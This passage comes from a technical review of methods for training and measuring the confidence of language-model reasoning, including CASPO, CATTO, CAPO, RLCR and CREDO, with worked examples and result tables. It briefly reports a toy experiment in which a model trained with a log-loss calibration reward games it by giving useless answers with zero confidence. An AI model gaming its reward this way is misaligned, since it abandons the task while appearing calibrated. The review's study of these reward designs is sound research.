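| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.320 means that the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident before attempting problems it went on to fail. Yet it was the only model whose confidence over the finished chain clearly improved the vote. On AIME 2024, its confidence was almost the same for correct and incorrect chains at the start, then diverged. The distilled model was more confident in correct chains at first but more confident in incorrect ones later. The imitating model was more confident in correct chains through most of the reasoning, although the scores of individual chains overlapped heavily.

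A confidence threshold that favors correct chains for one model may therefore favor incorrect ones for another model, or in another part of the same chain. Li and colleagues tried measuring confidence only in the parts of each chain where it had been higher for correct answers. Using the last 40% of each chain raised the accuracy of a vote among the top 5% of the reinforcement-learning model's chains from 60.1% to 63.5%. Using the first 60% raised the distilled model's top-10% vote from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below its plain majority vote. They chose these ranges on AIME 2024, which is also one of the four benchmarks. They also did not control for length, which may explain some of the differences between correct and incorrect chains.

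The strongest evidence that confidence over a whole chain tracks correctness comes from Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a chain's answer was right from its sequence of token confidences alone. They used 128 chains per question from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the DeepConf audit, and tested the network on questions that were not in its training data. The network separated right from wrong chains better than the average confidence over the final part of each chain did, and weighting the chains' votes by its score gave more accurate answers than a majority vote.

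Difficulty cannot explain the better votes, because a vote compares only chains for the same question. Length might explain part of the gain, because the network received up to 2,048 confidence values, with padding for shorter chains, and the padding may have indicated how long those chains were. But when Liu and colleagues looked only at chains of at least 2,048 tokens, which needed no padding, the network's internal representations still separated right from wrong more clearly than the raw confidence values did. This suggests that the order and pattern of confidence values contain information that DeepConf's minimum discards.

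Most of that information is near the end of the chain. Liu and colleagues moved a 64-token window along the chain and found that it generally predicted correctness better the closer it was to the end. Yet Zhu and colleagues found that most errors in the same model's chains came early. The model states its answer at the end, so its confidence there may reflect commitment to that answer. That commitment can form before the model writes the reasoning that is supposed to support it.

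## Training on pairs of steps and on token probabilities

Without training for the purpose, a model's token confidence separates correct steps from wrong ones poorly, so some researchers have tried to train models to show a larger difference. The most direct attempt is CASPO (Confidence-Aware Step-wise Preference Optimization), which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026. It trains the model on pairs of single steps using DPO, which makes a preferred text more likely relative to a rejected one.

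### How CASPO builds its pairs

The model writes a step $s_j$ in the context $q_j$, and CASPO averages the token entropy over the step's $L$ tokens:

$$\bar{H}(s_j) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} H_l$$

A low average counts as high confidence. A critic, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, then writes its own step $g_j$ in the same context. What happens next depends on whether the model's step is correct and how confident the model was in it.

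| Model's step | Confidence | Preferred text | Rejected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | No pair | No pair |
| Correct | Low | The model's step | Another step the model finds likely |
| Wrong | Any | The critic's step | The model's step |

In the pens problem, after two correct steps, the critic writes "25% of 8 is 2". If the model confidently writes the same step, CASPO skips it. If the model writes the same step but "4" was nearly as likely as "2", CASPO uses a pair that teaches the model to prefer "25% of 8 is 2" to "25% of 8 is 4". If the model writes "25% of 8 is 4", the critic's step is the preferred text and the model's step is the rejected one.

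The rule for uncertain steps can pair two steps that differ only in wording. Entropy may be high only because the model gives "So" and "Then" similar probabilities. The competing step would then probably be "Then 25% of 8 is 2", which is just as correct, and Chen and colleagues describe no check that would exclude it. Training on that pair would lower the entropy by teaching the model to prefer one wording.

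The test of correctness has a similar problem. The pseudocode counts a step as correct only if it equals the critic's step. Taken literally, this test would reject a correct step that is worded differently, such as "A quarter of 8 is 2". A working version must compare meanings, but the paper doesn't explain how.

Training runs in rounds, and the model from one round becomes the reference model for the next. The pseudocode builds the pairs only once, but in the experiments as described, the current model regenerates them each round. Regenerating them makes more sense, because a model's mistakes change as it learns. Most of the benefit came early. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 64.8% to 76.6% on MATH500 in the first round, and its score was the same after the last round.

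### Searching with the trained confidence

Chen and colleagues use the trained confidence in a tree search called Confidence-aware Thought, or CaT. The model proposes several next steps for each partial chain, and the search scores a partial chain by the product of its step confidences:

$$C(s_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} c_i$$

It drops any chain whose product falls below a threshold and keeps the best of the remaining chains. At the end it returns the finished answer with the highest product.

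A product like this needs confidences between 0 and 1, and the paper doesn't describe how it converts entropy to that range. One simple choice is $c = e^{-\bar{H}}$. After training, the average entropy was 0.22 for correct steps and 0.88 for wrong ones, which this formula turns into confidences of 0.80 and 0.41. Suppose every step in the pens problem has the average entropy for its kind, correct or wrong, and the threshold is 0.4.

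| Partial chain | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct steps, then "25% of 8 is 2" | 0.52 | Continues |
| Two correct steps, then "25% of 8 is 4" | 0.27 | Dropped |
| All four correct steps | 0.41 | Finishes |
| Five correct steps of a longer problem | 0.33 | Dropped |

The search stops the faulty chain at the right step, but it also drops a flawless chain at its fifth step because the product favours short chains. A different conversion or threshold would move the cut-off but not remove this bias.

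The bias matters for the fixed threshold and for the final choice between finished answers, but not for comparisons between chains with the same number of steps. Because CaT splits steps at line breaks and averages entropy within each step, the same reasoning would also tend to score better if the model wrote it on fewer lines.

### The reported gains

Before training, the average entropy of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.38 on correct steps and 0.42 on wrong ones. CASPO widened that gap from 0.04 to 0.66. It also reduced the ECE of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 0.184 to 0.081 on MATH500, while plain DPO reduced it only to 0.142. Entropy detected correct steps with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.72 for perplexity and 0.68 for the maximum token probability.

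Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 32.0% to 48.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 44.4% to 50.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 24.1% to 29.1% for a Llama model.

CASPO scores much higher than the untrained models but only slightly higher than rival training methods. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and AMC 2023 has 40, worth 2.5 points each. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the closest rival was a reinforcement learning method called PURE-VR, which averaged 47.5%. CASPO solved one more AIME problem and two more AMC problems. On the other three benchmarks it gained 1.0 and 1.9 points and lost 3.2, so its lead in the average comes entirely from those three AIME and AMC problems. On a stronger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, CASPO beat the best tree-search baseline by 6.7 points, or two problems, on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

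The critic may also account for part of the gain. Whenever the model makes a mistake, the preferred text is the critic's own step, so CASPO partly trains the model to imitate the critic. The critic scores 83.6% on MATH500, compared with 64.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. But imitating a stronger model cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 87.4% to 89.0% even though it started above the critic.

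The gains from the tree search are harder to interpret because they are nearly uniform within each group of benchmarks. CaT multiplied all three models' scores by between 1.069 and 1.071 on MATH500, Minerva-Math and OlympiadBench, and by between 1.049 and 1.052 on the five benchmarks outside mathematics. Real improvements usually vary with the task and the model, and a score of 93.8% leaves much less room for improvement than one of 37.5%. Chen and colleagues don't comment on the pattern. I would put little weight on these results until someone reproduces them.

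### What do the calibration figures measure?

The paper's text describes confidence as the negative average entropy, but its printed formula gives the average entropy, which would assign the highest confidence to the most uncertain steps. This is probably a misprint.

The missing conversion from entropy to probability matters more, because the ECE and Brier scores depend on it. These scores may also compare confidence with the correctness of final answers rather than of steps. The table that reports them lists accuracies of 64.8% for the untrained model and 76.6% after CASPO, the same as the models' final-answer accuracies on MATH500.

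If so, the fall in ECE has a less interesting explanation. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding ECE to accuracy gives the average confidence.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.648 | 0.184 | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.228 |
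| Plain DPO | 0.712 | 0.142 | 0.854 | 0.188 | 0.205 |
| CASPO | 0.766 | 0.081 | 0.847 | 0.142 | 0.179 |

On this reading, average confidence barely changed, and ECE fell because the model got more answers right. The Brier scores are better evidence that confidence itself improved. The last column shows the score each model would get if its confidence always equaled its average accuracy. The untrained model's actual score is 6% better than this baseline and the CASPO model's is 21% better, so the CASPO model's confidence seems to have become more informative.

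Chen and colleagues don't say whether the AUROC of 0.86 was measured before or after training, but it was probably after. If the two distributions of step entropy are bell-shaped with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.86 with the pre-training gap of 0.04 would require a standard deviation of about 0.03, which is implausibly small. The trained model's gap of 0.66 would require a more plausible 0.43. Without an AUROC for the same model before training, we can't tell how much of the 0.86 is due to CASPO.

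It is also unclear whether the critic judged steps, as described in the method section, or only final answers, as described in the discussion. The pseudocode and the list of limitations both support the first description. If the critic judged only final answers, the labels could not show which step was faulty.

Even with good step labels, low entropy could partly reflect style. Because the model has trained on the critic's sentences, it may have low entropy on steps that resemble the critic's writing and high entropy on the rest. If the critic also labelled the test steps, this difference would look like error detection. "Wait" and "Let's" became less frequent or levelled off during training, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model had internalised its checking, but a model copying the critic's style might show the same change. Testing the trained model on steps labelled by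 people would help to separate the two explanations.

### Can DPO calibrate a probability?

Because DPO leaves absolute probabilities unconstrained, it isn't obvious that it could produce calibrated confidence at all.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two steps, and the first is the preferred one in 70% of the training pairs. A calibrated model would give the first step a probability of 0.7. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the log-odds of the first step over the second. The DPO loss is lowest when

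$$\sigma(\beta\Delta) = 0.7, \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx \frac{0.85}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the new probability is 0.7, as it should be. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues used, it is 0.9998. Repeating the training moves the probability further from 0.7, because each round starts from the last round's model. After three rounds with $\beta = 1$ and the same mix of labels, the probability would be 0.93. If the labels always favour the first step, the loss has no minimum and training can widen the gap indefinitely. Training runs usually stop long before these limits, so the final probability depends on the learning rate and the number of updates.

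CASPO has no pairs that could teach moderate confidence either. It raises the model's confidence in correct steps and lowers it in wrong ones, with no intermediate target such as 0.7.

DPO could still improve discrimination. In the earlier example of a confident wrong digit, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.97 and "2" a probability of 0.03, so the entropy is 0.13 nats. Training on the pair moves probability from "4" to "2". When each has 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats and the model still makes the mistake half the time. With more training, both the entropy and the error disappear. The errors that remain after training would therefore tend to occur where the model still splits probability between tokens, which would explain why the entropy of wrong steps rose so sharply.

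### Evidence on DPO and overconfidence

Xie and colleagues argue that DPO makes models overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts, uses the logarithmic score, so the model's probabilities should match the frequencies in the data. DPO fits preferences, and the model can fit them better by exaggerating its probabilities. To test this, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which covered seven sets of questions.

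| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE fell after DPO, as it did for plain DPO in Chen and colleagues' study, so neither study shows plain DPO making calibration worse by this measure. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in their study to higher accuracy, but accuracy rose by only 3.1 points while ECE fell by 4.6, so average confidence probably fell a little too.

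The AUROC figures support their argument better. On GSM8K, the only mathematics dataset, AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 after DPO, with confidence measured by a form of P(True). Fine-tuning had an advantage on this measure because its training data included the same question about correctness, with the right reply. These results concern answers, so they don't contradict CASPO's wider entropy gap between steps.

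The case against DPO is stronger on factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 questions. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. They also gave more right answers at that level, but a larger share of their answers there were wrong. For Mistral-7B, that share rose from 4% before tuning to 25% after.

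Tuning usually combines several methods, so DPO is only partly responsible for overconfidence. In one family of models, supervised fine-tuning first narrowed the token distribution, and preference training then widened the lead of the model's chosen answer. A more direct test capped how far DPO could widen that lead, which removed up to 35% of the high-confidence errors that standard DPO produced. This suggests that the unlimited gap in the DPO loss is one cause of overconfidence.

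DPO may also make a model worse at noticing its own errors. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before training, 44.7% after DPO on examples of reasoning, and 46.3% after DPO on examples of checking. The trained models were more accurate, so their remaining errors may have been harder to spot.

Changing the pairs or their weights can improve calibration. *TUR-DPO* (2026) weights the updates by uncertainty so that unreliable pairs have less influence, and it reports lower ECE and Brier scores than plain DPO. However, it computes these scores from a verifier's probabilities and a judge's confidence, so they may be weak evidence about the model's own token probabilities.

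*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies DPO to confidence that the model states in writing. It takes a response whose stated confidence doesn't fit the correctness of a claim, corrects the confidence, and trains the model to prefer the corrected version. For example, training could favor the false claim "25% of 8 is 4" with a low stated confidence over the same claim with a high one. Both texts make the same claim, so the model learns only about the confidence. This avoids part of the problem with absolute probabilities, since the stated confidence is in the text that DPO compares.

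### CATTO's loss on every token

Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, add a second loss to DPO that acts on the probabilities directly. At each position in a training text, let $p_*$ be the probability of the token that the text contains and $p_{\text{alt}}$ the highest probability of any other token. The model's confidence $c$ is the larger of the two. CATTO estimates how likely the model's top choice is to be correct from the difference:

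$$\tilde{z} = \sigma(p_* - p_{\text{alt}})$$

It then penalises the distance between this estimate and the confidence:

$$\ell = \tilde{z}(1-c) + (1-\tilde{z})c$$

In a rejected text, $1-\tilde{z}$ replaces $\tilde{z}$, so that confidence in its tokens goes down. Training averages the penalty over each text and adds it to the DPO loss with a weight of 0.1.

The slope of the penalty with respect to $c$ is $1-2\tilde{z}$ if the estimate stays fixed. For the same confident mistake, in a preferred chain that contains "2", $\tilde{z}$ is $\sigma(-0.94)$, or 0.28, and the slope is +0.44. In a rejected chain that contains "4", the estimate is 0.72, CATTO replaces it with 0.28, and the slope is again +0.44. In both cases, lower confidence in "4" reduces the penalty, so training on either chain pushes the model away from its mistake.

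Training on the preferred text raises confidence in the correct first step, while training on the rejected text lowers it. If the two texts begin with identical steps, their penalties at each shared token add up to 1 whatever the confidence is, so these tokens have almost no effect. But Parikh and colleagues used separate chains from DeepSeek-R1 and sorted them by their final answers. Such chains rarely share their wording, so CATTO also lowers confidence in the correct steps of a rejected chain. In a chain like C, which reaches the right answer through a false step, it raises confidence in the false step. CATTO treats a token as "correct" if it appears in a preferred text, even when another would do equally well, such as "Then" instead of "So".

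For a fixed estimate, the penalty has the same form as the expected absolute difference between confidence and correctness, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. Parikh and colleagues defend it by proving that the average absolute difference is never smaller than ECE, but lowering this upper bound can raise ECE. For predictions that are correct 70% of the time, raising confidence from 0.7 to 1 cuts the average difference from 0.42 to 0.30 but increases ECE from zero to 0.30.

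In practice, CATTO reduced ECE on five datasets by between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points relative to plain DPO, with little change in accuracy. The largest reduction was on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence implies another, where ECE fell from 26.7% to 19.1%. That drop is well outside the variation between random seeds. The smallest reduction could be noise, especially because the test sets had at most 500 items. Even with CATTO, ECE remained between 15% and 26%.

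These experiments provide little support for the claim that DPO ruins calibration. On three of the five datasets, plain DPO changed ECE by less than half a point from the fine-tuned model it started from. The logarithmic score, used with the same estimate of correctness, did nearly as well as CATTO's penalty, so the improvement may come mostly from restraining confidence directly, whichever penalty is used.

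CATTO's confidence was also better for choosing between answers. When the model sampled eight candidates and kept the one whose answer had the highest confidence, accuracy on SNLI was 82.8%, compared with 68.5% for plain DPO. But this test and the ECE figures both used only the confidence of the answer token. The training loss covered every token of the reasoning, but Parikh and colleagues did not test whether confidence in the steps had improved.

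### Ranking chains during reinforcement learning

In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) change GRPO instead of DPO. They found that accuracy rose during GRPO training while AUROC, measured among chains for the same question, steadily fell. Their confidence score $f$ is the average log-probability of a chain's tokens, so it is higher when perplexity is lower.

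Their explanation starts from a way of rewriting GRPO. Up to a constant, and without dividing by the standard deviation, each update tries to increase

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} (r_i - r_j)\,(f_i - f_j)$$

So GRPO widens the confidence gap between right and wrong answers, but this need not improve AUROC, which depends only on how the chains are ranked. The sum is linear in the gaps, so doubling every gap doubles a positive sum without changing the order of any two chains. GRPO can therefore keep increasing the sum by widening the gaps in pairs it already ranks correctly, without correcting those it ranks wrongly. This doesn't prove that AUROC must fall. The evidence for a fall comes from the training runs.

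Their method, CAPO, replaces the linear sum with a logistic loss for each pair of a right and a wrong answer:

$$\phi = \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(f_{\text{right}} - f_{\text{wrong}})/\tau}\big)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. The loss is nearly flat once the right answer is well ahead, so such a pair influences training much less than a pair in the wrong order, where the loss is steep.

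If the four chains in the pens example have average log-probabilities of −0.2 (sound chains A and B), −0.5 (chain C) and −0.3 (chain D, which gives the wrong answer), their advantages at $\tau = 0.5$, omitting a constant factor, are as follows.

| Chain | Reward | GRPO, without the standard deviation | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| B | 1 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | +0.25 | +0.60 |
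| D | 0 | −0.75 | −1.50 |

CAPO gives the largest boost to chain C because C has the right answer but less confidence than D. The final answer determines the reward, so CAPO treats the model's justified doubt about "25% of 8 is 4" as an error to correct.

Because right answers can come from bad reasoning, Wang and colleagues filter the chains with a copy of the original model. They drop a chain with a right answer as a probable lucky guess if its perplexity under that model is above 2.5. They also drop a chain with a wrong answer if its perplexity is below 1.05, on the grounds that its reasoning was probably almost correct. In the example, chain C would have a perplexity of about 1.6 and pass the filter if the original model's scores were the same. The lower limit could also remove fluent, confident mistakes, which most need correcting. Still, without the filter, entropy gradually rose and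 accuracy stalled or declined.

CAPO improved the ranking of whole chains. On AIME 2025, AUROC was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.78 and 0.63 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was about the same as with GRPO or slightly better. When the researchers weighted the votes of 16 chains by confidence, CAPO's accuracy on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 was 5 points higher for both models, a difference of three problems.

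They deliberately leave aside whether confidence matches the probability of being correct, because perplexity isn't a probability. They also don't control for chain length, which accounted for DeepConf's apparent success on MATH500. If long chains more often end in wrong answers, a model could raise its AUROC by becoming less certain in them, without getting better at recognising a false step.

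## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A model can write down its confidence as a probability, which CAPO's scores are not, and researchers can reward the model when that probability is accurate. Damani and colleagues call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, its answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1.

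### Why honest reporting pays

Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

In the pens problem, the right answer of 6 pounds with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99. The wrong answer of 4 pounds gets −0.81 with the same confidence, but only −0.04 with a confidence of 0.2. RLVR would give 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, whatever the confidence.

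If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, as for any Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The model does best by reporting $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

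This second property does not hold for every proper scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaces the squared error, an honest report earns $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$.

| Chance that the answer is right | Honest reward, squared error | Honest reward, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With log loss, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more on average than an honest attempt whose chance $p$ of being correct is below about 65%. A larger bonus for correct answers would shrink that range but never eliminate it, because the expected log penalty rises infinitely steeply as $p$ increases from zero.

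Damani and colleagues reproduced the failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer "−1" with a confidence of 0. When trained with log loss, it gave that useless answer nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. Squared error produced a model that was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. On ordinary questions, though, the log-loss version did not resort to useless answers and did only slightly worse than RLCR. The toy prompt had explicitly offered the useless answer, and training can reinforce only what the model writes.

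The guarantee for squared error also depends on the weight of the penalty. With a weight of 2, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of being correct scores 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0. The largest weight that keeps the guarantee is 1. Damani and colleagues found that when the reward had no correctness term, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

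Even at the right weight, the theorem describes only the best possible behaviour, which training may not reach. RLCR rewards progress on hard questions less than RLVR does. Raising the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.1 to the expected reward under RLVR, but only 0.03 under RLCR if the model reports its confidence honestly. The theorem also concerns only the final answer. With a stated confidence of 1, Chain C earns the full reward despite its false third step.

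### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one paragraph. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of them, so that many answers had to be uncertain. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

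| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other six: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost removed the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On the other datasets it halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still large.

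After training on mathematics problems instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and RLVR had 0.26, with almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%). The second model matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR reached the same AUROC after a warm-up in which it imitated 500 analyses written by a stronger model. But the warmed-up model's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, because it often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Adding one line to the prompt raised its accuracy to 49.8%.

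Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, while an RLVR model that wrote the analysis had an ECE of 0.34.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. For a confidence of $q$, this is $2q-q^2$ if the answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

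### What RLVR does to stated confidence

In the table, the RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1 on both sets of tasks. The model therefore stated nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, right or wrong, which also explains the AUROC of 0.50. On HotpotQA, its ECE was lower than the untrained model's only because it got more answers right. On the unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

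*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports the same damage in two other models. After RLVR on mathematics, ECE on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.419 to 0.609 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.248 to 0.400 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Accuracy and ECE again add up to almost exactly 1 in both trained models.

RLVR does not always raise confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, rewarding only correctness. The model's ECE in mathematics fell from 0.472 to 0.199 while its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6%. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that average stated confidence stayed at about 0.91 and that accuracy moved closer to it. Stated confidence also ranked answers better after training. A model that starts out very confident has little room to become more so,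 and the harm to calibration then appears mainly on tasks where accuracy doesn't improve.

### Does RLCR cost accuracy?

Later comparisons are less favourable to RLCR on this point than the original paper. In Fan and colleagues' tests, RLCR scored 2.4 points below GRPO on mathematics and 2.8 below on code. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, report a loss of 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 for a Llama model trained to imitate long reasoning chains. Finlay and colleagues' larger model lost less than one point on mathematics but 17 on GPQA. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, however, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a gain of 1.2 points on mathematics.

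*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* varied the weight of the squared-error penalty and found that better calibration generally came with lower accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover how fast a model learns, so this result doesn't contradict it. One possible cause is the weaker reward for progress on hard questions, though none of these comparisons isolates that effect.

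### Confidence that clusters on a few values

A model trained with RLCR can report any confidence from 0 to 1 but may use only a few values. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong. When they then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model still used only a few values for each question.

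Reinforcement learning is slow to correct this because it learns only from numbers that the model writes. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says "0.9" in 98% of samples and "0.3" in the other 2%. The expected penalty is 0.57 for "0.9" and 0.21 for "0.3". The push towards the better report equals its probability times its advantage over the average:

$$0.02 \times (0.563 - 0.21) \approx 0.007$$

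If the model wrote each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × (0.39 − 0.21) = 0.09, about thirteen times as strong. Because the actual push is much weaker, average confidence barely changes with difficulty. After RLCR, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Damani and colleagues' charts seem to show the opposite, with RLCR's reports spread across most of the range on HotpotQA. But the charts sort confidence into ten bins, so a model that used only 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would still fill half of them. Their training data also contained many questions without enough evidence, which encouraged the model to report low numbers more often. They too got a weaker result with Qwen3-8B, the model used in the later studies, with an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA instead of 0.03.

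Wang and colleagues propose a supervised warm-up called CalibSFT. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each with the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's correctness (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, correct responses get 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15. They then draw equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model also trains on low and middling confidence. They train the model's reasoning on the correct responses only, and its stated confidence on all of them.

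Starting RLCR from this warm-up reduced ECE from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on general questions. AUROC rose by 4.0 points on mathematics and 1.9 points on general questions. Four other confidence-training methods also improved on average.

When Wang and colleagues trained RLCR without the warm-up, finer confidence scales ranked answers better on mathematics. AUROC was 73.6% with the words "low", "medium" and "high", 79.0% with whole numbers from 0 to 9, and 81.8% with probabilities. On general questions, however, the three words had the lowest ECE (24.1%, against 32.8% for probabilities). With the warm-up, two-decimal probabilities had the best ECE and AUROC on mathematics, so a fine scale seems to help mainly once the model has learned to use it.

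### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

Fan and colleagues see a deeper problem in having the model sample a number as text. If a model writes "0.6" half the time and "0.8" half the time when the true probability is 0.7, its average is right, but its expected squared error is 0.01 higher than if it always wrote "0.7". The reward also gives the training algorithm little information, since it shows that "0.9" scored badly but not that "0.8" would have scored a little better.

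Their method, CREDO, sets aside two tokens, $H$ and $L$, and has the model end its response at a point where one of them should follow. The confidence is $H$'s share of their combined probability:

$$c = \frac{p(H)}{p(H)+p(L)}$$

If $H$ has a probability of 0.6 and $L$ has 0.2, the confidence $c$ is 0.75. Since $c$ varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can compute exactly how to change them to reduce the squared error. The confidence is computed from probabilities, as in P(True), rather than written by the model, although a program can print it for the reader.

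The finer scale gives a program more choices of cut-off. On mathematics, CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds and RLCR only 15. In the most confident half of the answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.2% with RLCR. For models trained on code and tested on mathematics, the ECE was 0.117 with CREDO and 0.170 with RLCR.

Fan and colleagues also took models trained by other methods and replaced the confidence number each had written with an average of the digits it could have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the GRPO model, this raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 with no further training. Sampling a single number had discarded useful information in the model's probabilities. For RLCR, the change raised AUROC only from 0.831 to 0.852 and left ECE about the same.

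CREDO's training target mixes a response's own correctness with the success rate of its group, as CalibSFT's does. In the pens problem, where three of four chains are right, an equal mix gives the three right answers a target of 0.875 and the wrong one 0.375. The mix reduces noise, but a model that could always identify the wrong answer would still learn to report 0.375 for it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing pulls confidence towards the group average, and in their tests an unmixed target gave a lower ECE on code.

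Jenane and colleagues also avoid single right-or-wrong outcomes, using the disagreement among sampled answers, converted to a probability by Platt scaling, as the target for stated uncertainty. On trivia questions this gave an ECE of 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a squared-error reward based on each answer's correctness. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, the figures were 3.2% and 33.3%. AUROC was about the same for both, so the better target brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy but did not improve how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The comparison held the answers fixed and left out the reward for correctness, so it tests only the calibration half of RLCR.

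### One estimate before reasoning and one after

Before it starts reasoning, a model can estimate only how often it solves questions like this one, but afterwards it can judge a particular answer. Finlay and colleagues argue that these are different quantities that need separate targets. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before the reasoning and another after the answer. It scores the first against the success rate of the whole group of chains, and the second against whether the chain's own answer is correct. For the four pens chains, the first target is 0.75 for every chain, while the second is 1 for A, B and C and 0 for D.

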